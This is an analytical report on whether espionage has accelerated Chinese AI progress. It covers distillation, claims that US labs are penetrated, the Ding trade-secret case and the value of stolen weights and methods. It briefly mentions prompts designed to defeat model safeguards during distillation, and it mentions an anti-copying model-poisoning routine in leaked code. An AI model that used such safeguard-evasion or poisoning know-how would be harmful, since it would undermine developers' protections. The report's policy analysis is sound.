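# Whether espionage has materially accelerated rival states' AI progress

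## What counts as espionage and as material acceleration

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow close behind. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) put the usual delay at about half a year. That is short given that China's industry has much less computing power, partly because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Some observers credit Chinese spying on American laboratories. Others credit Chinese research and talent, the large body of AI work that anyone may read or download, or distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

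This disagreement is partly about facts. It also arises because some writers define "espionage" much more broadly than others, and because writers often assert that spying sped China up without saying compared with what.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Building one takes data, compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) and algorithms, the methods for turning data and compute into a working model.

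Well before the main training run, engineers collect text, computer code and images, much of it from the public internet, and remove duplicates and errors. They choose an architecture, the internal layout of the model, and test ideas on small models to learn which will still work on a large one. Such experiments account for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

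The next step is pre-training, the model's first large training run. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the numbers, called model weights, encode a broad range of facts and skills. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.

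Post-training, the later stages of training, teaches a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes post-training mainly in terms of two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates high-quality worked solutions. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it attempts difficult problems and is rewarded when an automatic check finds its answer correct, which makes successful strategies more likely next time. A model that starts out stronger solves more of the problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

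A thief could take something useful at every point along this path. Chip designs would help a country that cannot buy enough chips. The preparatory work produces training code, recipes for cleaning data and records of experiments. Records of failed experiments would show a competitor where not to spend money. Pre-training produces the weights. Post-training adds problem sets, the programs that check the answers, and the mixture and order in which a company uses the problems.

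Much of this consists of algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compares such methods with weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method does not but can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. A company can guard the servers that hold its weights, but its methods turn up in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak at a party. The two categories overlap, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

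Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and do not write down. Lohn gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips. These machines are hard to build even with stolen designs, and keeping one running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. Lohn adds that businesses now digitize more of this experience for AI agents to use, so hackers can reach a larger share of it.

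### Where espionage begins and ends

From here on, "espionage" means covertly acquiring secret information for a state, or with its direction or support, through insiders, hacking or other means.

The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes a similar line in American law. Section 1831 of Title 18 of the US Code, on economic espionage, applies to a person who steals a trade secret intending to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. Section 1832, on theft of trade secrets, applies to a person who steals a secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing that the theft will harm the owner. Neither offence requires that the recipient actually benefited from the secret. A conviction can therefore establish who took what, and for whom, without establishing whether the theft accelerated the recipient's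 progress.

| Conduct | Does it take a secret? | Does a state direct or support it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence service recruits an engineer to copy training code | Yes | Yes | Espionage |
| An engineer copies the same code to start a company | Yes | No | Private theft |
| A company hires a rival's engineer, who brings skills but no files | No | No | Lawful hiring |
| A company trains its model on answers obtained from a rival's model through disguised accounts | Disputed | Disputed | Unauthorized distillation |
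| A researcher reads a published paper or downloads a model whose weights are public | No | No | Open knowledge |

Real cases don't always fit the table's categories. China's government invests in AI companies and has run recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, so an engineer who copies files for a new employer may serve both private and state interests. A state that only benefits from a theft afterwards has not directed or supported it, so the case counts as private theft unless evidence links the state to the theft itself.

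Hiring also has a grey area. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report on Chinese economic espionage, acknowledges that the movement of talent is a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation. But people who change jobs can also take stolen files with them, and an unpublished method that an engineer remembers is somewhere between a skill and a file. Epoch AI lists gossip among the ordinary ways knowledge spreads between AI companies, yet the same conversation is espionage if one of the two people is secretly collecting information for a state. Chip smuggling is not espionage, because the smuggler breaks export law to obtain goods and learns no secret by doing so.

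### Why distillation counts separately

Distillation is harder to classify than any of these. The term originally meant training a small "student" model on the full set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible outputs. Most people now use it to mean training on a stronger model's written answers, which Epoch AI considers inaccurate. Developers can also have the stronger model clean their data or grade their own model's work. None of this is improper in itself, and companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the terms of the company that provides the stronger model. People who do this often query the model from disguised accounts.

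Government accusations multiplied in 2026, and the labels varied. In an April memorandum, the White House referred to industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The Washington Examiner reported on the memorandum under the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, used the phrase "stolen intelligence".

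There is a case for such language. The disguised accounts are a deception, and *18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage* covers obtaining a trade secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception" as well as by outright theft. The NSA, CISA and FBI also judged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

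Sokhansanj (2026), a legal scholar, objects in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that no secret is taken, because a distiller never enters the developer's systems and sees only the kind of answers any customer could get. Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Sokhansanj grants that coordinated accounts, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, may reveal more than an ordinary customer would learn, but still doubts that a trade secret claim would succeed. On this view, the clearest wrong is the fraud used to get access. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether distillation amounts to economic espionage under Title 18. The agencies' wording also leaves the state's role unclear, because a government can be aware of something without directing or supporting it.

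Whether distillation counts as espionage can reverse the conclusion. If distillation explained most of China's speed and stolen files explained almost none of it, two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether espionage had materially accelerated Chinese AI, because only one of them counted distillation as espionage. This report therefore treats distillation as a separate channel from espionage. CNAS also separates the two when it lists China's ways around the chip restrictions: obtaining or making more computing power, industrial espionage, and distillation.

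### Access, use and effect

A claim that espionage accelerated a country's progress has to establish that the country's agents obtained secrets (access), that its engineers used them (use), and that progress came sooner as a result (effect). *From Exploitation to Innovation* (Lindsay and Cheung, 2015), a study of Chinese cyber espionage, traces stolen data through a similar sequence of acquisition, absorption by institutions, and application against competitors. Lindsay and Cheung stress that value can be lost at every stage. Stolen files may go unread, or engineers may read them and find that their own method was already as good.

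Whether a firm or country uses the outside knowledge it gains access to depends largely on its absorptive capacity, the ability to understand such knowledge and apply it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) introduced the term and argued that this ability rests mostly on what a firm already knows, and that firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. In AI, absorptive capacity also includes hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

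However, the effect of a theft depends on the rival's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use what it steals. The engineers best able to use a stolen method are also the most likely to have found it themselves before long. A theft may therefore save a strong AI industry only a few weeks, even though it can use nearly everything it steals. A weak industry has the most to learn from a theft but may be unable to learn it.

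### Measuring acceleration by the counterfactual lag

The effect can be expressed in months. The counterfactual lag is how far behind the leader a country would be had the espionage not happened. The gain from espionage is then a subtraction:

gain = counterfactual lag − actual lag

A small gap between Chinese and American models is not in itself evidence of spying, because a country's actual lag does not show how far behind it would have been without espionage. For example, two hypothetical countries are each seven months behind the leader. Without espionage, the first would be ten months behind, so espionage gained it three months. The second country's spies stole nothing of use, so its counterfactual lag is also seven months and its gain is zero.

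In this report, acceleration is material when espionage removes a substantial part of the lag a rival state would otherwise have had. There is no exact threshold, but removing three months of a ten-month lag clearly qualifies and removing three days does not.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute fifteenfold a year, so it doubles roughly every three months. As a rough estimate, then, a stolen method that halved the compute needed for training would move a follower forward by about three months, if the follower could exploit it fully and had nothing comparable already. That would be a large gain for one method, though a thief might also steal several methods with smaller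 gains.

The gain from espionage tends to be smaller because, without it, a country could still read papers, hire people and see what its competitors' products can do. Epoch AI compares the last of these to the four-minute mile, because once one company has shown that something is possible, others pour effort into reproducing it. The value of a stolen method therefore depends on its shelf life, the time before the thief's own side would have discovered it or something better would have replaced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this ranges from weeks to years, depending on the method. Unlike stolen weights, even a method that arrives on the day of its invention has to wait for a new training run, a delay that Epoch AI puts, for illustration, at perhaps three months.

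Who receives the secret also matters. A country's lag depends on its best model, so a theft that lifts its fifth-best company to third place does not change the national lag unless the knowledge spreads.

### The rival explanations

People who consider theft decisive believe that Chinese companies would be much further behind without insiders and hackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that theft or leakage of methods could let an adversary make years of progress in less time. The NSA, CISA and FBI consider distillation decisive and describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

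Others think Chinese capability is mainly home-grown, built by able researchers who draw on open publication as everyone else does. People who hold this view can also accept that distillation happens. *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, a blog post from Interconnected, calls distillation a shortcut to useful training data, "Nothing more, nothing less."

Another position is that the channels depend on one another, because strong researchers make stolen or distilled material useful, and that material saves them compute for their own work. If this is right, the channels' contributions can't just be added together. In the invented example, suppose that losing either espionage or distillation alone would set the country back three months. Losing both might set it back far more than six months if each could have replaced the other, or only three if neither was any use without the other. There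 may then be no definite share of the credit that belongs to espionage, though the narrower question of what would have happened without it would still have an answer.

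## Claims that American AI labs are penetrated by Chinese intelligence

A claim that espionage sped up a rival's AI progress must first establish that the rival's spies gained access. Several well-placed people say that Chinese intelligence has spies inside the leading American AI labs. Few of them describe an actual theft, though. Most reason that the labs' security is so poor that theft must have happened.

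### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the longest case that Chinese intelligence has penetrated American AI labs. The Harris brothers, who work at the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former state hackers and special forces operators. They conclude that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party) and that other powers have probably penetrated them too.

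Harris and Harris's interviews are much better evidence that security is bad than that spies have exploited it. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws, one that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. By his account, managers heard about both and left them open for months. Harris and Harris infer that if they had heard of these flaws, Chinese intelligence probably had as well. But the researcher didn't say that anyone had used them.

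The brothers cite "dozens of sources" for their claim that the labs have poor security. For their claim that China has penetrated the labs, they rely mainly on a former defence official with counterintelligence experience, who judged that all of them were severely penetrated and said legislators would demand tighter controls if they understood this. They also quote a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, who said legislators would want to shut everything down if they knew how compromised one lab might be. The two remarks are similar, and because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether they came from the same person.

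During an earlier investigation, between 2022 and early 2024, lab insiders told the brothers that nation-states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher passed on a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably taking everything. A former senior intelligence official said that China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to Chinese university students.

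The official's account is the best evidence of access in the report because it identifies a victim, the kind of material taken and what happened to it afterwards. It would be stronger if it included a date or indicated whether Google published the same work soon after. The claim about weights doesn't name the lab, the thief or the model. Harris and Harris say later events justified the insiders' concerns, citing Chinese phishing of OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of AI secrets and Chinese hackers' theft of a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' cloud data. These incidents are serious, but none was a theft of a leading model's weights.

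There may be better evidence that the public can't see. The brothers blacked out many passages and randomized the length of the gaps, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing text describes thefts or only vulnerabilities. They also told Perrigo about an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, but his article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, identifies neither the company nor the attackers.

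### Researchers, executives and investors

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he criticized its security in an internal memo. He wrote that the labs were handing China the secrets of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, "on a silver platter". He relied largely on what an insider could observe. He said that thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets, that the companies did almost no background checks, and that people kept material on easily hacked commercial software and talked about their work at San Francisco parties.

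Aschenbrenner's account is useful testimony about security in 2024. His main claim about theft was a prediction that the labs would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He also wrote that American research was far ahead of China's, which is hard to reconcile with China already receiving all of it.

Aschenbrenner quoted a March 2024 post in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that the AI labs' security resembled Swiss cheese, that spies could simply bribe the cleaners, and that he assumed China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Aschenbrenner presented the passage as if Andreessen meant it, but the context suggests otherwise. According to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024), Andreessen was quarrelling with another investor, Vinod Khosla, who had asked whether he would open-source the Manhattan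 Project. Andreessen accepted the comparison for the sake of discussion and argued from it that the labs' security was hopeless. He concluded that the government must nationalize OpenAI immediately, then added, "Of course every part of this is absurd."

So the thread was meant as a *reductio ad absurdum* of Khosla's comparison. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) also reports that Andreessen did not want the government to step in. He may still think that the labs leak. The objections he listed begin with AI not being a nuclear weapon and companies being free to build it, and he did not specifically withdraw his remarks about security. But the thread should not count as testimony that China has the labs' code. Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI the week before, replied that a state could certainly steal its intellectual property easily, but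 this describes how hard theft would be, not whether it has happened.

Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, appears to be serious. *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), a summary of his views from their firm, a16z, says Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that it was always a delusion to think the companies could keep secrets. The nationality of a company's staff does not show that any of them passed on a secret.

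Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more careful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation in March 2025, he said he was sure that people were trying to steal "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and added that "they may be succeeding". The latter remark expresses a suspicion, though a chief executive who knew of a theft might not be free to say so.

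In October, Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is his personal estimate, and he worked at Anthropic only briefly. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he told Axios he hadn't stayed long enough for his shares to vest. He therefore at least doesn't stand to profit from the company's value.

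Most of the others have something to gain. Gladstone advises the US government on AI's security implications, and its report recommends public spending on security and offers further briefings in person. Amodei asked for government help in the same talk and defended export controls on chips, which hold back his Chinese competitors, although telling customers that thieves may be succeeding reflects poorly on Anthropic. Horowitz invests in AI companies and opposes restrictions on open models, as he explained in July in Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026). His position is stronger if nobody can keep a secret, because there is then less reason to keep models closed.

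These interests do not make the claim false. Gladstone wants much more secrecy and Horowitz wants less, so it is somewhat reassuring that both think the labs leak. But their agreement adds little evidence of theft, because both reason from similar observations about staff and security.

### From weak security to faster progress

Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. The labs' security is too weak to stop a capable state.
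2. Chinese intelligence is capable and wants what the labs have.
3. Therefore it has obtained their secrets.
4. Therefore Chinese AI has advanced sooner than it otherwise would have.

There is good evidence that the labs' security was weak, at least up to early 2025. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google DeepMind, which he thought might be the best protected lab, rated its own security at level 0 on its scale of 0 to 4. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and reached its intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than any gang. OpenAI responded that the security flaws the Gladstone report described "appear outdated", and Harris and Harris themselves heard that security had improved somewhat.

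Security at the labs has tightened further since. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. Determined insiders remain a problem. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), prosecutors in October charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Security improvements made in 2026 also would not undo any theft that took place in 2023.

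There is also little doubt about China's capability. In December, US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). An intelligence service that can breach those networks can probably also breach an AI lab.

China's motive for spying on American AI labs is clearer now than it was a few years ago. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security named an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as cybersecurity risks in September, so the ministry is paying attention to them. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee,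 though it was after the logins of AI policy experts. In 2024, however, Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet take artificial general intelligence seriously enough to invest in the most extreme espionage. If he was right, China was not yet making its full effort when the labs were easiest to steal from.

According to The Washington Times (2026), CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against cyberattacks, said in June 2026 that hackers linked to China were stealing AI capabilities that they "cannot build fast enough on their own". It said these hackers accounted for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. That percentage does not measure how many attacks succeeded, and most technology companies are not AI labs. CrowdStrike also reported that hackers had gained lasting access to technology organizations in North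 America, which is evidence of successful break-ins, but the newspaper's account does not identify any AI lab among the victims. A count of attacks also can't show whether China could have built the capabilities fast enough without stealing them.

How well weak security and a capable adversary support the claim depends on whether "penetrated" means that China has stolen something from at least one lab or from all of them. As a hypothetical illustration, assume that five labs each have a 30% chance per year of losing some secret to Chinese intelligence, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance that at least one lab loses something is 99.5%, while the chance that all five do is about 12%. In reality the risks are linked, because a method that works on one lab may work on the next, and this would raise the 12% figure. Still, it is much safer to say that China has stolen something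 from some American lab than that it has penetrated them all.

Harris and Harris go beyond even the stronger statement, writing that "we should assume" the Chinese government knows all the algorithmic secrets of all the American labs, because those secrets are clearly not hard to steal. That may be a sensible assumption for someone designing security, who has to plan for the worst, but it is not a finding about what China has. Even a lab that has been penetrated may not have lost its algorithmic secrets, since a spy in its sales department might never see any training code.

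Those who believe the labs are deeply penetrated rightly reply that successful spying leaves little public trace. Soviet spies took atomic secrets from Los Alamos during the Second World War, but the public learned about Klaus Fuchs, the most important of them, only in 1950. Governments also conceal what they detect, to protect their sources. The NSA, CISA and FBI's September warning about Chinese AI companies concerned distillation (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*), but the agencies may know of break-ins that they prefer not to discuss. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence against penetration. It is not evidence for penetration, though, because the public record would look just as empty if nobody had stolen anything.

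Similarly sweeping claims have been made before. In 2011 the security company McAfee reported breaches at more than fifty organizations. The report's author, quoted in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026), was convinced that intruders had compromised every sizeable company with valuable secrets, or soon would. He divided the world's 2,000 largest companies into those that knew they had been compromised and those that didn't yet know. No company could be a counterexample, because one that found no intruder would be counted among those that didn't yet know. If the claim was true, penetration is normal for large companies and can't by itself explain why China does better in some technologies than in others. For example, in 2025 Amodei estimated that Huawei was about four years behind Nvidia in chips, a much larger gap than the one between Chinese and American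 models.

The claim that access has led to faster progress has the least evidence. Harris and Harris assume that stolen methods have reached China's leading AI companies, but they admit they have no specific information about which ones. Lab researchers told the brothers that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Weights stolen in the period the insiders described would probably have mattered less. Aschenbrenner thought that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not help China much without the methods used to produce them.

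The people raising the alarm do not think that China depends on theft, either. Harris and Harris call Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage". They regard DeepSeek's models as independent progress and credit the company with three new techniques that together made its use of compute more than ten times as efficient. Amodei likewise said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the American labs' engineering innovations.

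Harris and Harris write that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs. In the future theft they describe, China waits until an American company is close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), then steals the model, sabotages the company's computers and finishes the work itself. Such a theft could decide the race even if espionage had contributed nothing to China's existing models.

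## Documented thefts and what a thief can do with stolen code

Court and company records are stronger evidence of theft than insiders' suspicions, but they cover only detected thefts. The most detailed record concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres.

### The Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 he copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this helped him avoid immediate detection, and he continued for almost a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a total of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105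 of them contained trade secrets.

The secrets concerned the hardware and software Google uses to train AI models. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the systems it builds around graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking any model's weights or the method for training one.

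Weeks after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software that assigns work to the chips in a data centre. In November an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7% stake. That month Ding sent a company chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

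Google did not know about either company. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as though he was there. In December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Later that month Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

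In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

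Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state, but it dated from months after he finished the main uploads in spring 2023. He applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai late that year, and prosecutors said he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Chhabria doubted that plans from the autumn could establish what Ding intended in April. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that he had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as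 "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding has appealed the theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

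On the present record, Ding acted as a private thief, and a win for the prosecutors would not by itself make this a case of espionage in the sense used here. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had ruled earlier that the economic espionage statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. A restored conviction would therefore establish that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, but not that the state directed or supported him.

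There is even less evidence that anyone used the files. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), but that describes an opportunity rather than actual use. Ding's lawyer replied that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the secrets, and no chip, cluster or software built from them is publicly known. Zhisuan had little time to build any, because the FBI seized Ding's devices less than seven weeks after the deal with MiraclePlus.

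In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of trade secrets. Because of the "or", this is not a finding that Zhisuan gained anything. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's achievements in AI have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. A denial was to be expected, but the Ding case offers no evidence that stolen secrets contributed to those achievements.

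The files might still have been valuable to another developer. InternetUA's *США запровадили санкції проти п’яти китайських компаній через викрадення ШІ-технологій Google* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, points out that export controls have made managing thousands of chips efficiently one of the main challenges for Chinese developers. Ding's lawyer, however, is reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) as comparing the files to one piece of a complex puzzle and arguing that the value came from the billions Google spent on infrastructure. The defence also said that Google's patents already disclosed much of the technology and that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury and the judge nevertheless accepted that Ding had stolen trade secrets, which by definition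 have some value because they are secret.

### Other cases, and the absence of stolen weights

In the best-known intrusion into a leading AI company, which led to no prosecution, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest work and took details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The breach happened early in 2023, and the New York Times revealed it in July 2024. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That belief was the company's own judgement, made without the FBI's help.

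Nobody has publicly traced a product to the forum intrusion, but the hacker may have found something more useful for building models than anything Ding took. Engineers who discuss current work are likely to mention which ideas succeeded, and that is the kind of algorithmic secret a competitor would want.

Recent cases involving the models themselves do not implicate China. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. If the allegation is true, the intended beneficiary was an American competitor.

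Chinese hackers stole portions of Google's source code in Operation Aurora, a campaign that also attacked several dozen other corporations, including Intel (ITIF). But Google announced the theft in 2010, years before today's language models existed.

No court case, company disclosure or government statement has publicly documented a state stealing a frontier model's weights, though undetected or classified thefts remain possible. The documented cases show that thieves gained some access, but they provide almost no evidence that the thieves used what they took and no evidence of a measurable effect on Chinese AI.

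### Why stolen designs may not be enough

Sceptics go further and argue that even a successful theft of code would achieve little without the tacit knowledge needed to use it, an argument that predates modern AI.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made an influential argument that designing nuclear weapons takes knowledge that documents don't fully convey. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The physics of a bomb was largely public and the laboratories had detailed computer simulations, but the simulations simplified reality, and designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. Designers acquired this judgement over years, by working beside experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests. MacKenzie and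 Spinardi concluded that if testing and design stopped for long enough, the judgement would die out with the people who had it. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented", and a later generation would have to reinvent them even if it had the documents.

The history of nuclear weapons gives them some support. Each new nuclear power could draw on more published information than the one before, yet later programmes were generally no quicker than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but didn't test a copy until 1949. Britain took until 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These delays are an imperfect measure of missing know-how, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which a spy's drawings could not speed up much.

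Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli apply a related argument to China in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019). They argue that complexity makes military technology hard to copy. A military aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while a recent one has about 300,000. More parts can interfere with each other in more ways, and a small error in one can disable the whole aircraft. Engineers learn to prevent such failures by designing, testing and producing earlier generations. This knowledge is spread across large organizations, so no single defector or set of files can supply it all.

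Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up with a rival's military technology. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany set out to match Britain's battleships. After Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, Germany had comparable ships within a few years, because its existing industries could supply most of the necessary skills. China has tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with its J-20. Despite extensive cyber espionage, the J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22, and the early aircraft flew with Russian engines because China could not yet make good enough ones. Chinese spies had plainly sought engine technology. ITIF describes the case of Yu Long, an engineer at an American aerospace company, who was arrested in 2014 after trying to fly to China with documents on the engines of the F-22 and F-35.

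China has since fitted its own engines to newer J-20s, so the obstacle delayed it by years but not permanently. Gilli and Gilli also show only that espionage did not let China catch up. They do not establish how far behind it would have been without espionage. If China would have been twenty years behind instead of twelve, espionage gained it eight years.

### How the argument applies to different AI secrets

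A thief can copy AI software perfectly, and an engineer can often test a stolen program in minutes, whereas a bomb designer had to wait for a nuclear test. How much know-how thieves need therefore depends heavily on what they have taken.

Chip designs fit the sceptics' argument best. To use the TPU designs in Ding's files, a company would need a team of chip engineers, a factory able to print such small circuits, and software written for the finished chip. Even simpler products present this problem. ITIF describes how Xiaorong You, a chemist, stole formulas for coatings used in food packaging. She also photographed laboratory equipment at her next employer to show her Chinese partner what machinery they would need in addition to the formulas.

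The software that runs a cluster of chips, and the training code that runs on it, are easier to exploit but still depend on the hardware they were written for. A company without TPUs could make little direct use of Google's TPU software, though it might learn from the design. Code for managing GPUs would transfer better, because Chinese companies use GPUs too. In either case, engineers would have to adapt the code to different networks and chips and then debug it. A team good enough to do this could probably write much of the code itself, so the theft would save it labour and failed experiments more than it would give it a new ability.

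An algorithmic secret may be short enough to remember. If it is a better way to schedule a training run, for example, a competent researcher at another company can read a one-paragraph description and test it on a small model. The tacit knowledge argument is much weaker here because the researcher already has the know-how. Compute is still an obstacle, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one and so needs testing at that scale too.

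People can also learn from code just by reading it. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked to the public. It included a routine meant to poison models built to copy Anthropic's product, which Lohn thinks Chinese readers would have noticed. Knowing that such a defence exists is useful even to someone who could not have written it.

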